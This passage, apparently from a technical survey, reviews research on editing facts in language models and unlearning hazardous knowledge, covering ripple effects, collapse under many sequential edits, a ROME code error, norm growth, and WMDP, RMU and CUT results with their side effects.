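Having the model write out its intermediate steps raised ROME's score from 7.4% to 19.9%, although the unedited model did slightly worse that way, falling from 40.5% to 39.5%. A plausible reason for the gain is that the written steps name each subject in turn, which gives the model the key that the edit depends on. Zhong and colleagues also introduced MeLLo, a system that leaves the weights unchanged and stores edits as text. It splits a question into smaller ones and checks each answer against the stored edits. MeLLo outperformed the weight-editing methods by a wide margin.

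The position of the edited fact in the chain should matter too, because the question names that fact's subject only when the fact comes first. When it comes second, the model must work out the subject from the first fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates these cases for GPT-J, using 240 two-step questions with the edited fact first and 359 with it second. It also scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and their combination separately, which distinguishes getting either fact wrong from failing to combine two correct facts.

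### Facts that should stay the same

Specificity is the degree to which an edit leaves independent facts alone, and the result depends heavily on which facts are tested. On CounterFact, which tests the same relation for other subjects, ROME lowered GPT-2 XL's score by less than three points. On RippleEdits, which tests other relations of the same subject, the same model kept only 37.6% of the answers it had known before the ROME edit.

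CounterFact compares the probabilities of two answers, while RippleEdits requires the model to write the correct one, which is harder. This difference could explain part of the gap between the two scores, but the gap is in the direction expected from shared keys. The damage is mostly to other facts about the edited subject, and much less to similar facts about other subjects.

Neither test covers everything. Cohen and colleagues note that RippleEdits does not check distant facts, such as whether an edit to the capital of France changes the population of Poland. They also cite *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, 2023), which showed that existing editing methods can have unwanted side effects and low specificity. A good score on one set of neighbours is therefore weak evidence that an edit was harmless.

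### Measuring both failures together

The early benchmarks used models that are now old, but later editing methods have the same two problems. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both on the same edits in GPT-J. For each edit, they counted how many of the facts that should change took the right new answer, and how many of the facts that should stay went from right to wrong:

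| Method | Wanted changes made | Facts meant to stay that were lost |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

On average, the five methods made 62.5% of the wanted changes but also lost 64.7% of the facts they should have kept.

AlphaEdit's high rate of loss is surprising, because the method is designed to protect other knowledge. It restricts each update to directions that have no effect on a stored sample of old keys. But it can't protect the key it has to edit, which other facts about the same subject share. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to spread an edit to related facts, did best on both measures, so reducing one kind of failure doesn't necessarily worsen the other.

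Huang and colleagues then examined which edits had which failures. Facts that should have stayed the same were lost more often when their keys were closer to the edited key, and also when the keys in that neighbourhood were more crowded. Wanted changes were more frequent when keys were moderately close, but very close keys could make them less frequent if the facts needed different new answers. Huang and colleagues note that they found these correlations across naturally occurring facts and did not vary the overlap while holding other things fixed.

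One of their theorems helps to explain why closeness can hurt. For two facts with keys k₁ and k₂ and intended values v₁ and v₂, it reduces to

|v₁ − v₂| ≤ ‖W + Δ‖ × |k₁ − k₂|

where W + Δ is the edited matrix and ‖W + Δ‖ is the most by which it can stretch any vector. If the keys are 0.1 apart and the values have to be 5 apart, the matrix must stretch some direction at least fiftyfold. A matrix that does this will probably disturb other inputs. Two closely overlapping facts can easily move together to similar answers, but logic often requires them to move to different ones.

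A second result applies when another fact must stay exactly as it was. If the cosine between that fact's key and the edited key is d, the largest possible edit is proportional to √(1 − d²), given a fixed limit on the size of the update. At a cosine of 0.6, the editor can still make 80% of the change possible without overlap. At 0.99 it can make 14%, and at 1 it can make no change. This requirement is stricter than necessary, because a value can move somewhat without changing the answer, but the result shows how little one fact about Portugal can be changed without affecting the others.

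Joint Neighborhood Optimization works out the new values for an edit and its consequences together before changing any weights. It penalises large changes to facts whose keys lie close to that of a protected fact, discourages widely different targets for facts with similar keys, and rejects edits whose estimated risk is too high. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, it scored 72.1% on logical generalisation and 72.4% on relation specificity, against 63.1% and 58.7% for the best competing methods. Its scores include the roughly 4% of requests that it rejected.

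Removing the method's penalty that protects nearby facts lowered relation specificity by 16.3 points and logical generalisation by only 1.3. Removing the term that coordinates the targets lowered logical generalisation by 10.9 points and relation specificity by 4.1. Since each part mainly improves one kind of result, the two failures seem to have partly separate causes.

These scores are not comparable with those from 2023, because Huang and colleagues gave every method a list of facts that follow from the edit and had it edit those as well. Much of the wanted change therefore comes from these added edits, and is weak evidence of whether the original edit alone would have changed the related facts.

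### Larger models, and the contrast with unlearning

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared editing and unlearning on 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, from families including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Mistral. They edited with AlphaEdit and unlearned with ReLearn, which in their set-up trains the model towards a replacement answer. The test questions covered biology, economics, history and physics, and ranged from broad, such as what the DNA double helix is, to very specific.

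The researchers conclude that the effects of editing spread too far and those of unlearning not far enough. Among the failures they recorded in open-ended answers, over-spreading was at 35% for editing and 15% for unlearning, while incomplete forgetting was at 20% for editing and 35% for unlearning. They also found more contradictions with editing (30%) than with unlearning (12%).

The main measurements behind this contrast are weak. Luo and colleagues define over-spreading as the average change in answers to related questions, but they measure it as 100% minus the accuracy on multi-hop questions. They classify the answers to these questions as ones that should change after an edit, so an edit that fails to reach an implied fact counts as spreading too far. For unlearning, they use the same accuracy to measure retention. An accuracy of 75% would mean 25% over-spreading after editing and 75%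 retention after unlearning, so part of the contrast comes from the definitions. They also give two different answers on whether editing spreads too far mainly from broad concepts or from specific ones.

Its results on reversed questions are easier to interpret. As the number of training examples grew, accuracy on direct questions changed at first, while accuracy on the reversed form of the same fact stayed high. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the models kept contradictory knowledge. This is a failure of what RippleEdits calls logical generalisation, and it occurs here in models far newer than GPT-J.

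### Implied facts that survive unlearning

Unlearning, like editing, can fail to reach facts that follow from its target. Suppose a model has learned that an invented novelist, Ingrid Solvang, was born in Bergen, and a developer has the model unlearn that fact. The model may still answer when asked which country she was born in. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, call this implicit knowledge and argue that unlearning should remove it too. Their benchmark, UGBench, tests for it with several kinds of question. A rephrased question asks for her birthplace in other words, and a subject-replaced question might call her the author of a particular novel. A one-hop question asks for something that follows from the fact, such as the country. A relation-reversed question asks which novelist was born in Bergen.

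If the model still answers a rephrased question, the method probably suppressed a particular wording and left the fact in place. That result tells us more about the method than about how the model stored the fact. If the model can no longer answer any rephrasing but still knows the country, it more likely stored the city and the country separately. It may never have derived Norway from Bergen, because another sentence in the training text had already said that she was Norwegian.

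Where that other sentence appears also affects whether unlearning should remove the country. If it is in the forget set, a model that had never seen the forget set would not know the country, so unlearning should remove it. If it is in a document the developer means to keep, the model should still know the country. The logical link between Bergen and Norway is the same in both cases, so logic alone isn't enough to decide which implied facts an unlearning method should remove.

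*DUSK* (2026) tests unlearning on documents that have some facts in common and others that appear only in the material to be forgotten. A good method would remove the unique facts and keep the shared ones. Nine recent methods often removed the surface text, but they either erased shared facts or failed to forget the target completely. The right outcome is clearer here than for most ripple effects because it depends on which documents contain a fact, not on which facts imply others.

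## Loss of general skills after one edit and after many

RippleEdits and CounterFact test facts connected to the edited one. Skills such as arithmetic and summarising have no such connection, so an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris should leave them unchanged. In 2024, researchers found that a long series of edits, and occasionally a single edit, damaged these skills too.

*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied four editing methods to GPT-2 XL and two 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. The edits changed facts from ZsRE, a set of questions about people, places and other entities. The paper then tested the edited models on eight unrelated tasks: solving arithmetic problems, judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions with a source passage, answering questions without one, choosing the next line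 of a dialogue, summarising conversations, finding names in a text and classifying sentiment.

Scores fluctuated but tended to fall as ROME edits accumulated. When MEND or MEMIT inserted several facts in one update, the damage usually grew with the number of facts. The worst results came from KN, which finds the feed-forward units that contribute most to a fact and changes only those. A single KN edit changed less than 1% of the first LLaMA model's weights but reduced its score on every task to nearly zero.

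Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to overfitting, meaning that an edit changes the weights more than the new fact requires. One ROME edit changed 20% of the entries in GPT-2 XL's edited matrix by more than 7.7% of their original value. After 15 edits, 72.8% of them had changed by that much.

### Gradual forgetting and sudden collapse

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* tracked the decline more closely. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time and tested them about every ten edits on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests, using 200 examples per task. Each edit concerned a different subject.

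With ROME, the damage came in two phases. At first nearly every new edit worked, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at the four tasks. Then, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit broke the model. It could no longer do any of the tasks or recall the earlier edits, and new edits no longer worked. Such an edit, called a disabling edit, broke the model even when it was made first. On average, disabling edits moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal ones.

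Models edited with MEMIT lasted longer, with GPT-J collapsing after about 1,400 edits. The edit that triggered the collapse did no such harm when the researchers applied it first, so no single edit explains the collapse. Under MEMIT, GPT-2 XL lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before it collapsed. That damage is more selective, but paraphrase detection may have been the task with the least margin for error.

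Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, used harder tests, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. These are the MMLU scores of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 after CounterFact edits made one at a time:

| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| 20 | 44.2% | 45.8% | 45.9% | 45.8% |
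| 50 | 27.0% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 44.3% | 45.9% | 45.8% |
| 500 | not reported | 0% | 45.6% | 45.8% |
| 1,000 | not reported | 0% | 45.7% | 45.7% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model scored close to that after 50 ROME edits and far below it after 100, because it no longer gave usable answers. Li and colleagues call this the muting effect, in which the model returns an empty string or random characters whatever the input.

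One of their arithmetic problems shows the stages before that point. A program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in its second, and 30% fewer than that in its third, for a total of 366. After 50 MEMIT edits, the model calculated the second and third months correctly but left out the first and answered 306. After 100 edits, it answered 126, the figure for the third month alone. After 50 ROME edits, it multiplied three by three and answered 9.

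A model that can't produce sensible text fails every test, so losing arithmetic and exam knowledge together at that stage isn't evidence that the two depend on anything in common beyond the ability to write an answer. Li and colleagues also found that editing affected different abilities to about the same extent, as one would expect from a general breakdown.

How many edits a model can take before it loses general skills depends on the model as well as the method. PMET left Llama 2 almost unharmed after 1,000 edits but reduced Mistral 7B's scores to zero after 20. Stable scores don't show that the edits worked. MEND kept Llama 2's scores steady, but in the earlier experiments GPT-J lost previous MEND edits almost immediately.

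Li and colleagues conclude that larger models and instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, withstand editing better, but their figures support neither claim well. In the Pythia family, ten ROME edits reduced the two smallest models' MMLU scores to zero but left the 1-billion-parameter model at its starting score of 25.5%. The 2.8-billion model fell from 28.0% to 22.7%, while the two largest, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, fell to 1.9% and 2.6%. All of these models started close to the level of guessing, so the test could detect a breakdown but hardly any loss of knowledge.

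The results for instruction tuning are also mixed. After 100 ROME edits, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B still scored 18.8% on MMLU, while the base version scored zero. After 100 MEMIT edits, the base version scored 24.6% and the tuned version scored zero. Before editing, the tuned version of Llama 2 was six points better at arithmetic than the base version, but under ROME its scores are within 0.3 points of the base version's at every stage, so some of those results may come from the wrong model.

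### The error in ROME's code

*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found that a single ROME edit could disable each of three models, and that the subjects of these edits were mostly single common words at the start of the prompt. Such edits, which *Model Editing at Scale* later described as a fundamental limitation of ROME, came from the programming error that mixed two versions of the key.

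*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* explains why editing those subjects caused collapse. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the first token of a prompt has no earlier token to attend to, and its key is very different from the keys of later tokens. If the subject is that first token, its key without a prefix hardly matches the average of its keys after random prefixes. The denominator in ROME's formula averaged 9.6 for normal edits to GPT-2 XL and 0.04 for the edits that caused collapse.

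Using the averaged key throughout prevented the collapse. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts ordinary text worse. Its worst value after any of these edits to GPT-2 XL fell from about 26,000 to 71, compared with 69 before editing. But the corrected program inserted only 5% of these difficult facts successfully, because the test prompts again put the subject first, where its key didn't match the one used in the edit. Adding random text before the test prompts raised the success rate to 100%.

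*Rebuilding ROME* tested the correction on 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J. With the original code, the edited model gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 62% of cases, and preferred the right answer for neighbouring subjects in 52%. A broken model would get about half of these comparisons right by chance. With the corrected code, the figures were 98% and 60%, and the model kept its general skills.

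Both runs used the same model and the same facts, so how GPT-J stores its knowledge can't explain the difference. The early collapse happened because the editing program divided by a number close to zero. Damage this severe can therefore come entirely from the program, even when it looks as if one fact about a common word supported all of the model's abilities.

The correction did not stop the slow decline. With the corrected code, GPT-J scored 81% on neighbouring subjects when the researchers made each of the 5,000 edits on a fresh copy, compared with 60% after they made the same edits in sequence. The error also can't be why MEMIT collapses, since no single edit causes that collapse. It is unclear how much the error contributed to the ROME results of Gu and Li and their colleagues, who used the EasyEdit toolkit.

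### How small shifts add up

An unrelated fact receives a small fraction of each edit, set by the overlap between the keys. As an illustration, suppose that each edit shifts an unrelated value by 0.05, where 1 is the size of a full edit, and that every shift is in an independent direction. The total then grows with the square root of the number of edits:

0.05 × √400 = 1

After 400 edits, the value has moved as far as a direct edit would have moved it, although each one alone had little effect. If all the shifts were in the same direction, 20 edits would be enough.

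Real edits seem to fall between independent and identical changes. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, the sum of the absolute changes to the matrix was about seven times as large after 15 edits as after one. Independent changes of equal size would make it about four times as large, and identical changes 15 times. A few unusually large edits could also explain why it was more than four times as large.

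This kind of accumulation produces a steady decline, without any sudden acceleration in the damage. Four times as many edits cause twice the shift. It could produce a collapse like MEMIT's only if the edits themselves got larger.

### Growth in the size of the weights

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, derive how an edit changes the size of the matrix. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix,

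‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (|v_new|² − |v_old|²) / |k|²

where ‖Wₙ‖² is the sum of the squared entries after n edits. An edit replaces the matrix's old output for one key with a new output, so the matrix grows whenever the new output is longer than the old one. Liu and colleagues found that both outputs get longer as the matrix grows, but the new one does so faster. Each edit therefore enlarges the matrix by a percentage, like compound interest, and the larger matrix makes the next edit larger. Their measurements of MEMIT on Llama 3 and GPT-J fit exponential growth closely.

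Suppose the squared size of the shifts in the earlier illustration grows by 1% with each edit. The total shift is then about 3.6 instead of 1 after 400 edits, and about 72 instead of 1.6 after 1,000. A model could decline slowly for hundreds of edits and then fail within a few hundred more, even if no edit was faulty.

Other measurements also show that the edited weights grow out of proportion to the rest of the model. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that GPT-2 XL's edited matrices grew under all four methods tested, while the other layers stayed the same size. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) report in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* that the edited matrices in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 grew to more than ten times their original size under MEMIT and to twice their original size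 under AlphaEdit.

A layer whose output becomes much larger can outweigh the others. Gupta and colleagues argue that this helps edits succeed, because the edited layer overrides what the rest of the model computes, but that the model also loses skills that need information from other layers. This kind of damage can occur even when the edited fact and the lost skill have nothing in common except that both pass through the same network.

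*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) tracks the condition number instead, the ratio between the most and the least that a matrix can stretch a vector. A high value means a small change can have a large effect. The condition number rose rapidly under every method tested, and the paper predicts that the 201st edit will disturb a model much more than the first. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) also links declining skills to growth in both the size and the condition number.

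These are correlations, but Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of limiting the growth. Before each edit, they rescaled the new value to the typical length of values in the unedited model without changing its direction. Average editing success rose from 51.9% to 89.3%, and models went through more than four times as many edits before they deteriorated. The models started with the same overlaps between facts with and without rescaling, so growth must be responsible for much of the collapse.

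### How many edits current methods sustain

Gupta and colleagues put the limits of earlier methods at a few hundred successive edits for ROME and MEMIT and about 3,000 for AlphaEdit. Their method, ENCORE, reached 10,000 edits without loss on six general tasks. It penalises growth of the matrix and stops adjusting a new value as soon as the new answer becomes the most probable. Without that stop, edited facts had average probabilities of 65% to 99%, compared with 39% to 52% for facts the unedited models already knew.

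ENCORE inserts facts in batches of 100, so 10,000 edits change the weights only 100 times. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) uses the same batch size for 10,000 edits to Llama 3 and adds tests of mathematics and coding. Its method, RLSEdit, preserved general skills better than MEMIT, ROME or fine-tuning. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) extends such tests to 20,000 edits in 200 batches.

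The largest number of edits tested is 30,000, in *More Edits, More Stable* (2026). Three methods, StableEdit, UltraEdit and RLEdit, kept an instruction-tuned Llama 3's scores on five GLUE tasks largely stable, while scores under other methods fell rapidly. But a model can keep its general skills without retaining the edits. When Liu and colleagues inserted 20,877 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 one at a time, the model preferred the new fact in only 60% of cases under UltraEdit and 65% under RLEdit, not far above chance.

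The limits also vary with the model and the kind of edit. In the same study, AlphaEdit retained 97% of 19,086 ZsRE edits in Qwen 2.5 but only 22% in Llama 3. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports that AlphaEdit failed almost completely on Llama 3 after 7,000 edits. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found that 100 successive edits of medical facts with MEMIT reduced LLaMA models' scores on arithmetic and general-knowledge questions to zero, while AlphaEdit preserved most of their skills.

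Edits that insert free text instead of single facts are harder. *ManiEdit* (2026) tested such edits on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Two existing methods reduced the model's scores on three GLUE tasks to nearly zero within 100 edits, and a third did so within 500 edits. One of the first two was RECT, which Gu and colleagues had designed to protect general skills by discarding the smaller changes in each update. The paper's new method kept the scores near their original level for all 500 edits.

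Controlling growth protects the model from collapse better than it protects similar facts. With the rescaling method of Liu and colleagues, Llama 3 retained 98% of the 20,877 CounterFact edits, but its score on neighbouring subjects fell from 89.8% to 60.4%. Interference between overlapping keys could explain this loss, although with so many edits, some of the neighbours may have been edited themselves.

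## What is lost when hazardous knowledge is removed

An edit targets one fact, so it is fairly clear which answers should stay the same. Removing hazardous knowledge is less exact because the target is part of a subject, and nobody can list all the facts in it. In virology, for example, the developer has to separate hazardous knowledge from the rest of the field using a limited sample of text from only one of the two.

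### The WMDP benchmark

Much of the research on this problem uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

WMDP uses proxy questions because publishing truly dangerous ones would itself be a risk. Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of knowledge: general science, which a model should keep; specialist knowledge, such as expert-level virology; and knowledge of how to make weapons. WMDP tests the specialist knowledge. Li and colleagues plan to remove the knowledge about weapons by removing the specialist knowledge it builds on.

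The plan therefore needs forgetting to spread towards weapons knowledge without reaching general science. The researchers tested whether it spreads towards weapons knowledge with 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two models had similar scores on these and the public biology questions before unlearning, and their scores on both sets fell to similar levels afterwards. A method that makes a model forget hazardous knowledge well beyond the samples used for unlearning may also make it forget general science.

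To measure how much removing hazardous knowledge harmed the model's other abilities, the researchers used MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades out of ten.

### How RMU and CUT work

Most unlearning methods train on a model's answers. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains on its hidden states at one chosen layer. For text in the forget set, it minimises

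|h_new − c·u|²

where h_new is the hidden state in the model being trained, u is a random direction chosen at the start and c sets how far to push. For text in the retain set, it minimises

|h_new − h_old|²

where h_old is the hidden state in a frozen copy of the original model. The total loss adds the two, with a weight α on the retain term. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

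An earlier version of the method, CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), uses a different target for the forget set, h_old + c·v. Here v is a control vector, a direction meant to lead from expertise to ignorance. Li and colleagues computed it by telling the model that it was a novice in some topic, then that it was an expert, and subtracting the expert hidden state from the novice one.

The two versions are easy to confuse because the paper's abstract names RMU, while the results in the text are for CUT. The subject scores below are for CUT. Ko and colleagues, whose results follow, tested the RMU model that Li and colleagues released.

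CUT used c = 50, which can move hidden states very far. Suppose two forget-set texts have the hidden states (3, 1) and (1, 3), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. If v is (1, 0), their targets are (53, 1) and (51, 3), with a cosine similarity of 0.999. Transformers rescale hidden states to a standard size before each later layer uses them, so those layers would receive almost the same input for both texts. RMU does this more directly, by using the same target for every text.

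A large push also makes small overlaps matter. At an overlap of 20%, a push of 50 units moves another hidden state by about 10 units, roughly three times that state's original length in the illustration. Only the retain term opposes this, and only on texts that resemble the retain set.

### Damage by subject

Li and colleagues applied CUT to Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, two open models from 2023, to remove the hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They didn't try to remove chemistry, because they were unsure whether the benefit would justify the cost to general skills. These are the scores in percent:

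| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (WMDP) | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| Hazardous chemistry (WMDP), not a target | 44.2 | 40.5 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| Virology (MMLU) | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| Computer security (MMLU) | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| College biology (MMLU) | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
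| College computer science (MMLU) | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

On this test, Zephyr's virology accuracy fell to chance, and it lost about a third of its computer security knowledge. These losses barely show in the MMLU average. If all 57 subjects count equally, a 30-point fall in one lowers the average by about half a point.

Zephyr's three-point loss in college computer science is too small to mean much, since MMLU has only 100 questions in that subject. Yi lost 15 points there and 38 in computer security. Yi started with higher scores, but it may also have had less protection from the retain weight α, which was 5,000 for Zephyr and 7 for Yi. The two weights aren't directly comparable because hidden states differ in scale between models, but the gap is large enough that model size can't be assumed to be the cause of Yi's larger losses.

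CUT's damage is much more selective than that of the other methods tested on Zephyr. SSD, which weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set, left accuracy on hazardous biology at 55.2% while lowering college biology to 48.6% and overall MMLU to 41.5%. CUT removed far more of the hazardous knowledge and left college biology almost unharmed.

Selective damage of this kind is better evidence about the model, provided that the retain set protected virology and college biology equally. It roughly did, because it was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles on all subjects that does not focus on either field.

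Li and colleagues collected retain sets closer to the hazardous material, such as general biology papers with the hazardous topics filtered out. They didn't use them because CUT worked better with retain text that was clearly different from the forget set, "so as not to relearn the unlearned knowledge". This hints that general biology and the hazardous topics really do overlap. The retain term only keeps hidden states where they were, so if applying it to general biology text undoes the forgetting, the two kinds of text probably have similar hidden states at the layer where the term applies. But the filter may also have let through some of the target material, and the paper gives no scores for the comparison.

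Part of the virology loss may have a simpler explanation, which is that the forget set included some introductory virology. The biology forget set consists of research papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and such papers explain a lot of ordinary virology. Ko and colleagues wrote 1,000 harmless questions around words from these papers, then discarded those that were invalid or answerable from the papers. Only 105 remained, which they attribute to the amount of benign text in the corpus. If introductory virology was in the forget set, the method removed what it was meant to remove, and the fault lies in the choice of text. Newer methods for dual-use knowledge try to separate hazardous from benign material more finely.

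### Law, economics and physics

Li and colleagues also used CUT to remove ordinary school and university subjects from Zephyr. The forget sets were textbooks. For each subject, they checked a neighbouring one that should have stayed:

| Removed subject | Its score | Neighbouring subject | Its score | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 | 58.6 → 50.8 |
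| Economics | 60.2 → 29 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 | 58.6 → 56.1 |
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 | 58.6 → 56.6 |

The fall in the total MMLU score includes the loss in the removed subject, so it overstates the collateral damage. The losses in neighbouring subjects are easier to interpret. The margin above chance fell by 84% in jurisprudence, 43% in econometrics and 11% in mathematics.

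The damage seems to follow similarity of text more than dependence between bodies of knowledge. Physics depends on mathematics, so if dependence determined the damage, removing physics might have been expected to harm mathematics. Jurisprudence and international law have a looser logical connection but use much the same vocabulary. The researchers had also removed most equations from the textbooks, so the physics forget set contained little that looked like mathematics. But Zephyr already scored close to chance in mathematics before the removal, so the test could hardly have detected a large loss.

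### Knowledge holes

A multiple-choice test only checks which of four letters a model picks. Ko and colleagues asked unlearned models to write full answers to harmless questions and used a language model to grade the answers from 1 to 10. They call a question a knowledge hole if it is valid, its answer isn't in the forget set, the original model answers it well, and the unlearned model answers it badly.

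They tested RMU on Zephyr-7B with hazardous biology as the target. They also tested three methods that train on outputs, using Mistral-7B and 50 harmful samples on subjects such as drugs and weapons. GAKL raises the model's error on the forget set and keeps its outputs on the retain set close to the original ones. LLMU also raises the error on the forget set, and in addition teaches the model to give unrelated answers to harmful questions. NPOGD treats the forget set as examples of answers to avoid. The adjacent prompts are the questions built around words from the forget set:

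| Method | Average grade on adjacent prompts | Share with the lowest grade after unlearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.85 → 4.50 | 45.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% |
| LLMU | 7.26 → 3.45 | 38.5% | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| GAKL | 7.26 → 2.26 | 75.2% | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| NPOGD | 7.26 → 3.66 | 31.7% | 53.5% → 53.6% |

RMU barely changed Zephyr's scores on MMLU or on a test of school science, where the score went from 81.3% to 81.2%. But Zephyr's answers to 48 of the 105 adjacent prompts became incomplete or nonsensical. Before unlearning, none of its answers to these prompts had received the lowest grade. With so few prompts, the failure rate for similar questions could plausibly be between about 36% and 55%. This rate applies only to questions built around words from biomedical papers, so an ordinary user would see such failures much less often.

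RMU seems to have ruined nearly half of the answers and left the others almost unharmed. With 45.7% of the answers graded 1 and an overall average of 4.50, the rest must average about 7.4, close to the original 7.85. Under LLMU and NPOGD, the answers above the lowest grade average only about 5, compared with 7.26 before, so the damage was less all-or-nothing.

Free-form answers may also reveal more damage than multiple-choice tests because they are longer, and a model that writes one wrong word has to continue from it. If each token had a 0.5% chance of an error that ruined the answer, a one-letter answer would fail 0.5% of the time and a 200-token answer 63% of the time.

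Ko and colleagues searched for questions that expose failures, which they call latent prompts. For RMU, they reduced 1,627 of these to 75 by removing invalid, overlapping and repetitive ones. The unlearned model failed on 74 of the 75 (98.7%), though the way the prompts were selected made such a high rate almost certain. The original model averaged 7.75 on the same prompts, so the failures are real losses caused by unlearning.

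The search was meant to look beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the forget set, but the prompts it found for RMU were still mostly about viruses, vaccines, diagnostics and treatments. For the three other methods, they ranged over cooking, folklore, education and entertainment. One GAKL model, asked how to recognise an edible mushroom, wrote the word "here" over and over. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the forget sets, the models and the questions that started each search also differed. Still, like the subject scores, it suggests that RMU's damage is concentrated near its target.

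### How much of the damage comes from the procedure

Several LLMU experiments vary the procedure but start from the same original model, so differences between their results can't come from how that model stored its knowledge.

Ko and colleagues followed one training run. The harm score is the share of the model's answers to questions in the forget set that a classifier flags as harmful.

| Training step | Harm score | Average grade on adjacent prompts | MT-Bench |
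|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not reported | 7.26 | 6.70 |
| 400 | 0.54 | 7.16 | 6.50 |
| 600 | 0.04 | 7.01 | 6.32 |
| 740 | 0.00 | 3.45 | 5.08 |

By step 600, the model had stopped giving nearly all of its harmful answers, and its answers to the adjacent prompts had barely worsened. Almost all of the damage to those adjacent answers came in the last 140 steps, which removed the remaining 4% of harmful answers. If the harmful and harmless answers had depended heavily on the same component, they should have declined together. They mostly did not, so the decision to train until the harm score reached exactly zero probably caused much of the loss.

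Chance can evidently also make a large difference to the amount of damage, even when the method, model and forget set stay the same. The researchers repeated LLMU with three random seeds, this time changing all the weights at a lower learning rate. The average grade on adjacent prompts was 5.24, with a standard deviation of 2.05 across seeds and repeated answers. Repeated answers from the original model varied by only 0.12.

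They then tried to repair an LLMU model by training it on the harmless questions it had failed. The average score on adjacent prompts returned to 7.49 with one training loss and 7.23 with another. But harmful answers also returned, and the harm score rose from zero to 0.10 in one case and 0.90 in the other.

Both losses restored the harmless answers to about the same level, but one brought back nine times as many harmful answers as the other. This counts against a strong version of the claim that harmless and harmful answers share a mechanism. How much harmful behaviour returns must depend largely on the form of the training, and perhaps on how far it pulls the whole model back towards its old state. A partly shared mechanism could still explain why the harmful score rose above zero in both cases.

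A new search found other prompts on which the repaired models failed. Of these prompts, 65.5% received the lowest grade under the first loss and 15.0% under the second, compared with 89.4% before the repair. Fewer of the new failures were therefore complete, but these prompts had again been selected because the models failed on them.

Ko and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage by adding the failed prompts to the retain set and unlearning again, which they did three times. The share of adjacent prompts with the lowest grade went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then up to 65.2% and down to 27.6%, while the harm score was zero every time. On 600 latent prompts added to the retain set, the average grade rose only from 1.11 to 2.25, so direct protection helped less than one might expect. Changes in the retain set and random variation could both have produced the swings between rounds, which makes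 them hard to attribute to anything in the original model.

### Predicting the damaged subjects

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) looked for side effects by comparing a model's internal features before and after unlearning. Its method, MNEME, uses a crosscoder, a network that learns one dictionary of features from the hidden states of two models. Each dictionary has roughly 100,000 features, and each input activates about 100 of them. Every feature has one vector for the original model and one for the unlearned model. If the unlearned model's vector is much shorter, unlearning has weakened that feature.

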